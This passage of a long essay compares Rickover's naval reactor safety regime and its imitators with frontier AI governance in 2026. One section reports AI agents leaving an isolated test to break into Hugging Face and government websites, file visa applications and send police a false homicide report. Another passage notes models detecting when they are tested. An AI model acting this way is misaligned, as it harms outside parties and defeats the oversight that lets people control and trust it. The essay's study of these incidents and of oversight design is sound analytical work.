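Britain's first nuclear submarine, Dreadnought, entered service in 1963 with an American reactor plant, and British-built reactors followed. The Royal Navy has had no publicly known accident of the kind the American program counts, but its record of roughly 800 reactor-years by 2025 is too short to prove much. If the Soviet navy had as much reactor experience as the American one, its five accidents occurred over 7,700 reactor-years. At that rate, a navy would average about 0.5 accidents in 800 reactor-years and would have about a 60 percent chance of having none (e^−0.52).

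British faults are more informative. In May 2000, while the submarine Tireless was in the Mediterranean, a crack in its reactor cooling system caused a leak. The Royal Navy recalled its other attack submarines to check for the same flaw, and Tireless spent about a year under repair in Gibraltar.

In January 2012, operators at Dounreay, in the north of Scotland, detected low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of a naval test reactor. The cause was a microscopic hole in the metal around part of the fuel. The reactor was run ahead of those in the fleet to reveal such problems. The Ministry of Defence restarted it that November but did not tell Parliament about the problem until March 2014, when it also decided to give the missile submarine Vanguard a new core for about £120 million.

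The fission products at Dounreay stayed inside the plant, so the fault was not a reactor accident under the American definition. A similar fault on an American ship would not appear in the program's count of reactor accidents.

### What the comparison can separate

Water coolant cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet reactors had it too. Its steadying effect could not prevent the accident on K-431 when the control rods were lifted out. Having a single government customer is not enough either. The Soviet Navy had no shareholders, but its shipyards had deadlines, which can lead managers to cut corners as easily as the pursuit of profit can.

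Long tenure alone does not explain the record either. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov commanded the Soviet Navy from 1956 to 1985, almost as long as Rickover ran Naval Reactors, and the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov led the scientific side of the Soviet naval reactor effort for even longer. Any of these conditions may still help when combined with others.

The US Army had the same national wealth and industry behind it as the Navy, but its SL-1 reactor had a fatal accident. Like the Navy's reactors, SL-1 was small, water-cooled and government-owned. However, its design broke Naval Reactors' stuck-rod rule, and its operators had seen control rods stick in the months before the accident. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that Rickover's technical standards explain the Navy's safety record better than American wealth and industry do.

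Four of the five Soviet accidents happened during construction, repair or refueling, when a ship depends on the yard as much as on its crew. Control of shipyard work is therefore a stronger candidate explanation than accounts focused on training submariners suggest. Rickover's representatives watched the yards for lapses in this work. Soviet yards had inspectors too, so the important difference may have been whether an inspector could stop work without losing his job.

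The effects of culture, training, recruitment and money are much harder to separate. The American program selected its volunteers and trained them in long courses and on working prototypes, and Congress paid for it all. The Soviet Navy was weaker in most of these areas at once. Comparisons between airlines have the same problem. Reason (1997) found that a passenger's risk of a fatal accident in 1995 varied by a factor of 42 between airlines with similar aircraft and licensing standards. He attributed most of the difference to safety culture, but an airline with a poor culture may also have less money for maintenance and fly into worse airports. A better test would be an organization that adopted Rickover's training and inspections without his budget or his choice of recruits.

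## Attempts to copy the program elsewhere

Several organizations have adopted parts of Rickover's program, an approach he expected to fail. In 1979, a House subcommittee was considering what to do about civilian reactors after Three Mile Island. Rickover told it that people had asked him for years how he ran his program and were disappointed that he had no "simple, easy gimmick" to offer. One admiral wanted a single procedure for his failing ships, and Rickover thought he was looking for a checklist that would work like magic. He warned the subcommittee that requiring one or two procedures would not solve the problem, and that nobody could use "the pieces which you like" and discard those that were "too hard".

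Taken strictly, this warning cannot be disproved, because anyone can blame a failed copy on whatever it left out. Rickover did not always follow it himself. Krahn points out that the program started with the Navy's existing selection standards for enlisted recruits and strengthened them. In 1983, after he retired, Rickover assessed the company that ran Three Mile Island and judged its management competent to operate the undamaged reactor there, although the company had not adopted his whole system.

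A more modest version of the warning, that some parts of the program are useless without others, is easier to check. For example, hiring people from the program was not enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. All four operators in the control room when it began had run reactors in the Navy. They cut back the emergency cooling partly because their civilian training had taught them to worry about overfilling the system.

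### Milton Shaw and the breeder reactor

Milton Shaw worked for Rickover in the 1950s on the plants for Nautilus and the carrier Enterprise. From late 1964 to 1973 he ran the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development division, which paid for civilian reactor research at the national laboratories. He brought Rickover's standards and manners with him. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), he once used a contractor's celebratory dinner to tell its managers everything they had done wrong. The company's president, Chuck Rice, praised them instead and nearly lost his job.

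Shaw had reason to be dissatisfied. At the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, too much pressure had ruined a large coolant pipe, and replacing it took a year and cost millions of dollars. The operators then discovered that all sixteen drives that turned the reactor's control cylinders were installed backwards. The Idaho site had relied on its remoteness and on experienced people who trusted one another to do their jobs. Rice wrote that a formal system of procedures and reviews replaced that arrangement in less than a year.

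The reactor performed very well after reaching full power in August 1969. Its designers had expected to refuel it every 21 days, but it ran for 34 days or longer at a time and operated about 80 percent of the year, even though a fault in any of 400 systems could shut it down. Shaw's discipline may have helped, but so did the work of the reactor's designers and crew.

The same standards did more harm to a safety experiment called the Loss-of-Fluid Test. Engineers planned to break a coolant pipe on a small reactor, withhold the emergency water and study the melting fuel. They meant to use ordinary commercial power-station parts and expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. Shaw stopped the project when it was about a tenth complete, because he thought unreliable parts would produce unrepeatable results. The new standards were so strict that manufacturers refused to bid on one of the pumps,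 and construction halted from May 1968 to October 1970. The reactor did not have its first nuclear test until December 1978. Shaw was right that an experiment should be repeatable, but engineers learn less about ordinary plants from a test that uses specially made parts.

Shaw also thought it wasteful to study an accident that good engineering would prevent. Between November 1970 and March 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a broken pipe on an electrically heated model and found that steam could keep all the emergency water out of the core. The commission quickly tightened its licensing rules. This research went ahead under Shaw, but the commission's regulators had no research budget of their own and depended on his division for it. Rickover remained responsible for his reactors throughout their working lives. Shaw developed reactors that utilities would run and other officials would license,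 so he had less reason to want bad news about them.

Shaw's main goal was a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Till (2007), an account by a veteran of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, describes how the federal government took over direction of the breeder work from Argonne and spread it over several laboratories and companies. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Shaw rejected Argonne's proposed test reactor as too small and had the Hanford site in Washington State design a larger one, the Fast Flux Test Facility.

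Rofer, who was working in the Los Alamos reactor division when it closed, writes in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015) that from about 1968 Shaw put all of his division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder and dropped the alternatives. Argonne's director had protested in 1967 that his laboratory existed "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge". Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, admired Shaw's singleness of purpose, though he said in an interview quoted in Nuclear Green's *Milton Shaw Part I* (2008) that "in many ways he drove me nutty".

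The breeder program became very expensive:

- **Fast Flux Test Facility:** Congress authorized $87.5 million, according to GAO's *Problems in Developing the Atomic Energy Commission's Fast Flux Test Facility*. A later GAO review put the total at $1.153 billion, including $613 million in supporting costs. That leaves $540 million for the facility itself, about six times the authorized amount. GAO listed changes in standards among the causes, along with inflation, poor estimates and design changes.
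- **Clinch River:** This was to be the demonstration power station, in Tennessee. Its estimated cost rose from $699 million to $3.6 billion, according to GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982). Congress ended the project the following year, before anyone had built the reactor.

The Hanford reactor did run, starting in 1982. But the Energy Department could not find a mission to cover its operating costs of nearly $90 million a year and decided in 1990 to close it (GAO, *Fast Flux Test Facility on Standby, Awaiting DOE Decision on Future Missions*, 1992).

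Rofer blames Shaw for more than the evidence supports. She suggests that the safety research he cut might have prevented the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But the Idaho test was designed for the sudden break of a large pipe, not for a stuck valve, as at Three Mile Island, or a tsunami that knocks out the power for cooling, as at Fukushima. She also lists causes of the breeder's failure that Shaw could not control, including discoveries of uranium and worries about the spread of nuclear weapons.

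She is more convincing when she says the breeder involved more technical unknowns than a naval reactor. She considers Shaw's narrow focus typical of the naval program, but Rickover had developed water and sodium plants at the same time and dropped sodium only after both had run. Shaw gave up the alternatives before he had a working commercial breeder. Rickover also had a customer who wanted submarines whatever the price of uranium.

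### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After Three Mile Island, American utilities realized that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of Nautilus (*Ann Winters*, American Nuclear Society).

INPO copied Rickover's use of expert inspectors, and many of its staff came from the Navy. About every two years, a team that includes people from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at a power station:

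1. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work and questions them.
2. It compares what it has seen with the best practice at other plants.
3. It presents its findings to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.
4. INPO tells the other chief executives the grade at a private meeting.
5. The utilities' mutual insurer takes the grade into account when it sets the plant's premium.

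INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures and accredits operator training. It does not design plants or choose a utility's staff, and it has no power to shut down a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had that power, so INPO could leave out that part of Rickover's system.

At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, INPO's private pressure worked much better after the government closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant's management privately for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the top executives soon left.

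American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Automatic scrams fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to between one and two in 1990. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Most of the gain in output came in the 1990s, when many utilities faced more competition and refueled their reactors faster. The drop in scrams is better evidence of INPO's effect, because it came earlier and was one of INPO's main goals. But output and scrams both measure reliability, and a plant can run smoothly while a serious fault develops. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that INPO and the commission had both missed. Acid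 had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure.

David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the system worked because the industry supplied the best experts. He thinks reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than no reviewers.

### The Energy Department under Admiral Watkins

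James Watkins, one of the few naval officers at Rickover's retirement dinner, became energy secretary in March 1989. He had commanded a nuclear submarine and served as Chief of Naval Operations. His department owned a network of aging nuclear weapons plants. That June, FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

Watkins sent inspection groups called Tiger Teams to the department's sites, and they found thousands of violations. He halted plutonium work at Rocky Flats that November. He could order inspections and stop work as Rickover had, but he had far too few government engineers who could tell contractors whether a proposed repair was good enough. He also served less than four years.

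In 1993 the independent board that Congress had set up to oversee the weapons plants recommended that the department improve its technical staff. Krahn worked for this board when he proposed borrowing the naval program's personnel methods. He said the department's written rules on selecting, training and qualifying people were already much like the program's, but the two organizations differed in how seriously they applied them. Rickover kept his engineering officers longer than the Navy's normal tours, which ruined their chances of promotion, and some resigned their commissions to stay with him as civilians. Krahn concluded that the department could keep such people only if its headquarters jobs were attractive and prestigious.

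In 1994 Congress let the department hire some technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules. That September, the board's staff noticed that workers at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee were breaking the storage rules meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction. The contractor stopped most of the plant's nuclear work, some of it for years. The department's own representatives were on site and should have found the problem first.

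Rocky Flats never resumed making weapons parts, and the department's last production reactor, in South Carolina, ran only briefly in 1992. This does not prove that Watkins failed, because closing an unsafe plant may be the right decision even if it never reopens. The Cold War was also ending, and the country needed fewer new weapons.

### NASA before and after Columbia

NASA was already studying the Navy's methods when it lost the shuttle Columbia. The two organizations began comparing methods in August 2002 and published a report on SUBSAFE that December. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. NASA and the Navy published their report on Naval Reactors that July.

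The Columbia accident board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This arrangement closely resembled the separation of powers in SUBSAFE.

NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual experts called warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, thought this created a second chain of command alongside that of the engineers who did the work. In 2006 NASA moved the authority to the engineering managers at its centers. These managers knew the hardware and still did not report to the shuttle's program managers, but they were closer to the work than the board had wanted.

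That June, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that if the foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait at the space station for rescue. Discovery returned safely in July. Under SUBSAFE's rules, the same two objections would have kept a submarine from sailing, but NASA had copied the right to object without the right to block a launch.

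The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights, the second on Columbia, and none in the 22 flights that followed. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²², or about 68 percent, so the later record cannot show whether the reforms helped.

### Britain after the Nimrod fire

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air. All 14 men aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) drew on the Columbia report and on SUBSAFE.

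The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it was safe to fly. The contractor had left more than 40 percent of the hazards in the safety case unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate all military flying. Britain also made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for the safety of particular aircraft. It borrowed Rickover's idea of personal responsibility but gave regulation to a separate body, though the duty holders and the regulator both still belong to the Ministry of Defence.

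In 2014 the Royal Air Force grounded its cadets' gliders because it could not show that they were airworthy. Most stayed grounded for at least two years. The decision was unpopular and applied the same principle as objective quality evidence, which suggests that the reforms changed how the organization made decisions as well as how it was structured. The accident record cannot show whether the new system has saved lives, because fatal accidents are too rare and military flying has changed too much since the war in Afghanistan.

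### Australia's new nuclear navy

Under AUKUS, Australia plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new class with Britain. Australia has never had a nuclear power station, and its only operating reactor is for research. The reactors will arrive sealed, with enough fuel for the life of the submarine, so Australia must learn to operate and maintain them but not to design or refuel them.

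Australia divides the work that Rickover combined. The Australian Submarine Agency acquires the submarines, and the Royal Australian Navy will operate them. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, a separate body that began work in November 2025, licenses and inspects nuclear activities. The regulator has more formal independence than anyone who checks Naval Reactors, although it answers to the same defense minister as the agency and the navy.

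The arrangement will be weak if the regulator cannot find enough experts. Few Australians have worked on naval reactors, and the regulator, the navy and the shipyards all need them. Australian sailors have been training at the American nuclear school since 2023, and shipyard workers are learning at Pearl Harbor. American and British submarines should begin rotating through a base near Perth in 2027, which will give Australia practice before it owns a reactor.

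As of October 2026 there is no operating record to judge. The supply of submarines is also uncertain. The Pentagon reviewed the agreement in 2025 and kept it, but American yards are still building too slowly. American law also allows a sale only if the president certifies that it won't weaken the US fleet.

### Comparing the copies

| Copy | Technical competence | Independent authority | Control over people | Power to stop work | Stable money |
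|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw's breeder program | Strong | No | Partial | Yes | No |
| INPO | Strong | From each company, not the industry | Through training standards | No, but the government has it | Yes |
| Energy Department | Weak | An outside board that only advises | Weak | Yes | No |
| NASA | Strong | Partial | Partial | The administrator can overrule | No |
| British military aviation | Mixed | Yes, within the ministry | Partial | Yes | No |
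| Australia | Still developing | Yes, under the same minister | Through foreign training | Yes | Promised |

These ratings are rough judgments, and several could reasonably be changed. Shaw's program, the clearest failure, had no independent authority and lost its political and financial support. The Energy Department had too few competent engineers and a shrinking mission. INPO, which has the best measured results, combined strong expertise, steady funding from its members and a government regulator that could close a plant. None of the copies had anything like Rickover's control over who entered the program and who stayed.

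This is limited evidence, because an element could match the successes by luck. Suppose that two of the five copies with a record had succeeded, and that each element was present in two of the five. The chance that any given element would be present in only the two successes is 1 in 10. With five independent elements, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

Most of these organizations also copied the Navy after a disaster or a scandal. An organization at its worst often improves anyway, because bad luck rarely lasts and everyone is paying attention. A fairer test would compare these organizations with others that had similar disasters and copied nothing. Even so, INPO's record is evidence against Rickover's strict warning. INPO took the pieces it could use and left out most of the rest, and the plants it inspects became much more reliable.

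## Government and frontier AI at the end of 2026

No American agency has power over frontier AI comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a reactor. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and decide when they are safe enough to release. Many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running software and using websites with little human supervision.

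### Four possible arrangements

A government can deal with frontier AI in four main ways:

- **State-owned laboratory:** The government employs the researchers and owns the computers and the models.
- **State program with contractors:** The government pays for the work and makes the main technical decisions, while companies do most of it. This is the closest to Naval Reactors.
- **Licensed private companies:** Companies own their models but need a regulator's permission to train or release them, much as a utility needs a license to run a reactor.
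- **Voluntary self-regulation:** Companies set their own limits, and the government can only ask for more.

No state-run project appears to exist at the frontier, whether as a state-owned laboratory or as a state program with contractors. Abu Dhabi's government owns an institute that builds general-purpose models, but they have trailed those of the leading companies. A secret project is possible, but it would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide.

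The American government is mainly a customer of frontier AI companies. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the Defense Department made agreements with major technology companies to run commercial AI on classified military networks. An earlier dispute showed how little control a customer has. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without company rules that might limit lawful military uses. *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that after months of negotiation, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Naval Reactors has more control over its laboratories because it can replace the company that runs them.

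China comes closer to licensing. Companies there must register public generative AI services with the internet regulator before launch, and the regulator can refuse, although its reviews have focused largely on forbidden content. The United States licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and in 2026 it briefly applied export controls to two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration lifted those controls around the end of June, after a standoff. Export controls restrict who can have a product but don't give the government a say in how a company builds or tests it.

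At the US federal level, frontier AI developers regulate themselves voluntarily, but California and the European Union have binding rules. Both require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither requires a license to train a model.

### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a state AI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would start one by 2027 or 2028, though this was more a forecast than a wish. He thought AI much more capable than people would decide wars, so no government would leave it to a startup. He also thought companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. His safety argument was that someone would have to decide whether to slow down once AI began to improve itself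 quickly, and that a project with a clear chain of command and a comfortable lead over China would be able to.

Aschenbrenner expected the companies to keep doing much of the work under an arrangement like the Pentagon's with its aircraft makers, which would be a state program with contractors.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers'. The commission focused the recommendation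 on beating China and did not say who would judge whether the result was safe. Congress does not appear to have acted on it.

The history of the Manhattan Project weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got past the project's defenses. Ord concluded that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A project that had put off its safety work until the end would then have little time for it. A trained model may be easier to guard than an idea, since a thief has to copy an enormous file, but a rival that knows the method can train its own model.

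The research organization Forethought examined the choice between one project and several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It weighed three effects of merging the companies' work:

- **Racing:** The companies would stop competing with one another, but China might speed up in response.
- **Security:** The government could protect a single project better, but spies would also try harder to get into it.
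- **Power:** Whoever controlled the project would have no domestic rival, and outsiders would find it hard to check what they did with it.

Forethought could not tell whether merging projects would make racing or security better or worse overall. It tentatively concluded that a single project would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. This objection applies to both a state-owned laboratory and a state program with contractors, since a government could misuse the models in either case.

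### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department, which houses the civilian half of Naval Reactors, already has a large AI program. On November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that, too, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order required the department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments in one system, which researchers would use to train scientific models and build agents that test hypotheses. The department had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to demonstrate the system on at least one national problem.

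In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The Genesis Mission is therefore a state program with company partners, but its purpose is to use AI for science. It gives the department no authority to direct the companies' work on their own frontier models or to decide when they train or release one. The laboratories' computers and security-cleared scientists could help start a state frontier project, though the leading companies have far more computing power.

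### Agents that went outside their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* that OpenAI models also got into government websites in the United States and Australia.

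TVN24 reports that an Anthropic model in testing filled in a public form on the State Department's website to apply for 20 visas, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department said it had not processed any of the applications and that nobody had breached its systems. Claude also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

The visa applications did little harm, but the delay in finding them is worrying. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department about the applications on October 8, about five months after the first was submitted. During that time a model under test could reach a real government service, and the company did not know that it had done so.

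OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had probed American government sites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

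Unlike the utility at Shippingport, which had Rickover's representative in its control room, the companies chose these pauses themselves and kept the right to decide when to end them.

### The White House accord

In August the administration had already finalized a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government powerful models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later the White House still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

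On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists the commitments). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. In an order the same day, he told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the term does not mean that the technology has passed a new threshold.

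Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, heads it. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* names the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

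Under its charter, the force must review the risks and the existing channels for reporting incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It does not build or license AI. Jay Clayton has worked in corporate law, financial regulation and prosecution, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* By contrast, the law requires the director of Naval Reactors to have a technical background and experience in the field.

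### From a promise to deadlines

The force first acted on October 9, when it responded to Anthropic's disclosures by telling all AI companies to report incidents involving their models promptly and to repair the damage. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

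At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the advisers will evaluate risks to computer systems and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. The meeting also started the 120-day period for the task force's own report, which should be due around February 12, 2027.

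The Justice Department has more power to punish a company, at least after something has gone wrong. It set up its own task force in October and announced it on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the group will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and write guidance on prosecutions. Under the same memorandum, the group will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

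On December 3 administration officials met the six companies and agreed on dates for parts of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
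| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines give outsiders something to check, but each company will hire its own auditor and set its own standards, and a committee of its own board will judge whether it has complied. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

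### A new Congress

Binding rules are more likely to come from Congress, where Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A business leaders' group wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, which would be much closer to licensing.

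Trump opposes government regulation of AI and could veto such a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. There is some support to build on, since a House caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members from both parties.

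### Who has invoked Rickover or nuclear safety

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often concern weapons and treaties. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and only one of her four categories is domestic safety regulation. Many critics think the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful if it shows that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

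In about 2018, two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, took Rickover as their model in the War on the Rocks article *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* They mainly admired how fast he got a reactor to sea. They wanted the Navy to create an office to build AI-enabled weapons, led by one person with a technical background who reported to the Chief of Naval Operations. The leader would control training, choose the staff, and draw extra authority from a Pentagon AI center, as Rickover had from the Atomic Energy Commission.

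McLemore and Jimenez also wanted sailors to learn enough theory not to trust an algorithm blindly, and military officers, rather than the companies that built the weapons, to oversee them. They noted that switching off an AI system might be safest in a confused situation but dangerous in a fight. A scram on a submerged submarine poses much the same problem. They credited the Navy with more than 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident", but Naval Reactors does not claim that, and it has a formal category for such incidents.

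David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety policy, made a broader proposal in an essay for *The Atlantic* in fall 2026. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarizes it. Robinson blamed the recent incidents on how quickly and flexibly people at AI companies work. He wanted the companies to operate like airlines or nuclear plants, with several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also warned that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them, and may behave differently afterward.

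David Victor, the INPO adviser, wants AI companies to review one another as nuclear utilities do. In the Los Angeles Times, he separates two jobs that people call regulation. One is learning about new risks and spreading the lessons, and the other is imposing rules and penalties. He wants a consortium of the big companies to do the first, starting with those that work in the United States. Companies would be reluctant to lend it their best engineers, so he suggests paying well to recruit others who worry about controlling AI. He thinks Anthropic's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, serves a similar purpose but isn't independent enough.

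Victor sees a serious obstacle to his own plan. Companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they expect the government to step in if they fail, and he doubts the American government can still make that threat credible for AI. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom supports his concern.

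## Which parts of the model would work for frontier AI

If the United States set up an office modeled on Naval Reactors to direct frontier AI work, it could give companies orders and would not need to threaten them with regulation. The office would decide what to train and under which safeguards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others would do the work as its contractors. No such office exists, but in 2026 the companies adopted several practices that resemble Rickover's, and the early results suggest which of his methods could carry over.

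### One official who can stop a training run

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that, around the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's employees decided how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume training. Many of them own shares that could lose value if a rival gets ahead. A government director with a fixed term and no shares could wait without losing money. Stopping is also easier in AI training than on a submarine, because engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can restart from one later.

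OpenAI has proposed an arrangement closer to SUBSAFE than to Rickover's single director. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the proposal would let several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each veto a training run. It would also make the managers in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The vetoes make a run easier to stop than to start, which is right if a bad run could do great harm.

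The main argument against a powerful director is that the director could use the position for purposes other than safety. Rickover controlled the reactors, but the fleet's commanders decided where the ships went, and each ship needed a crew who could refuse an illegal order. A few people with a very capable model could spy on political opponents or break into their computers without anyone else's cooperation. The power to stop work is less dangerous, but a director could still use it to punish a contractor whose executives had criticized the president.

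A state program could reduce this danger by dividing authority as the Navy does. The director would decide whether a model was safe to train, and a different official would decide what it would be used for. A law could require a permanent record of every government use, open to inspectors and to both parties in Congress. But both officials would work for the same president, who could replace them, so the separation would depend on whether Congress and the courts were willing to enforce it.

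### Engineers who can argue with the contractors

The director's orders would accomplish little without a staff who understood the work. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Rickover never faced such a gap, because in 1950 there was no civilian reactor industry to outbid him.

Still, Rickover's Washington office needed only 359 people in 1980, including clerks. Paying that many people $1 million a year each would cost $359 million, far less than the overrun on the program's spent-fuel building in Idaho. Congress would have to allow the salaries, but it has exempted technical experts from civil-service rules before. The laboratories' staff would be contractor employees and could keep their present pay.

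Some experts will also accept less money for this kind of work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000 and hired more than a hundred technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The American center has had less stable leadership. Its first director left after about a year, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that another new director was on the way.

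A government program could probably hire enough good evaluators to test finished models, but it might need years to build a staff that could overrule a contractor about how to train one. Only a few companies have trained the largest models, so nearly everyone with that experience works or has worked for a future contractor. Many are not American citizens, which would usually keep them out of classified work. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly once they leave those companies.

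### Field representatives and embedded evaluators

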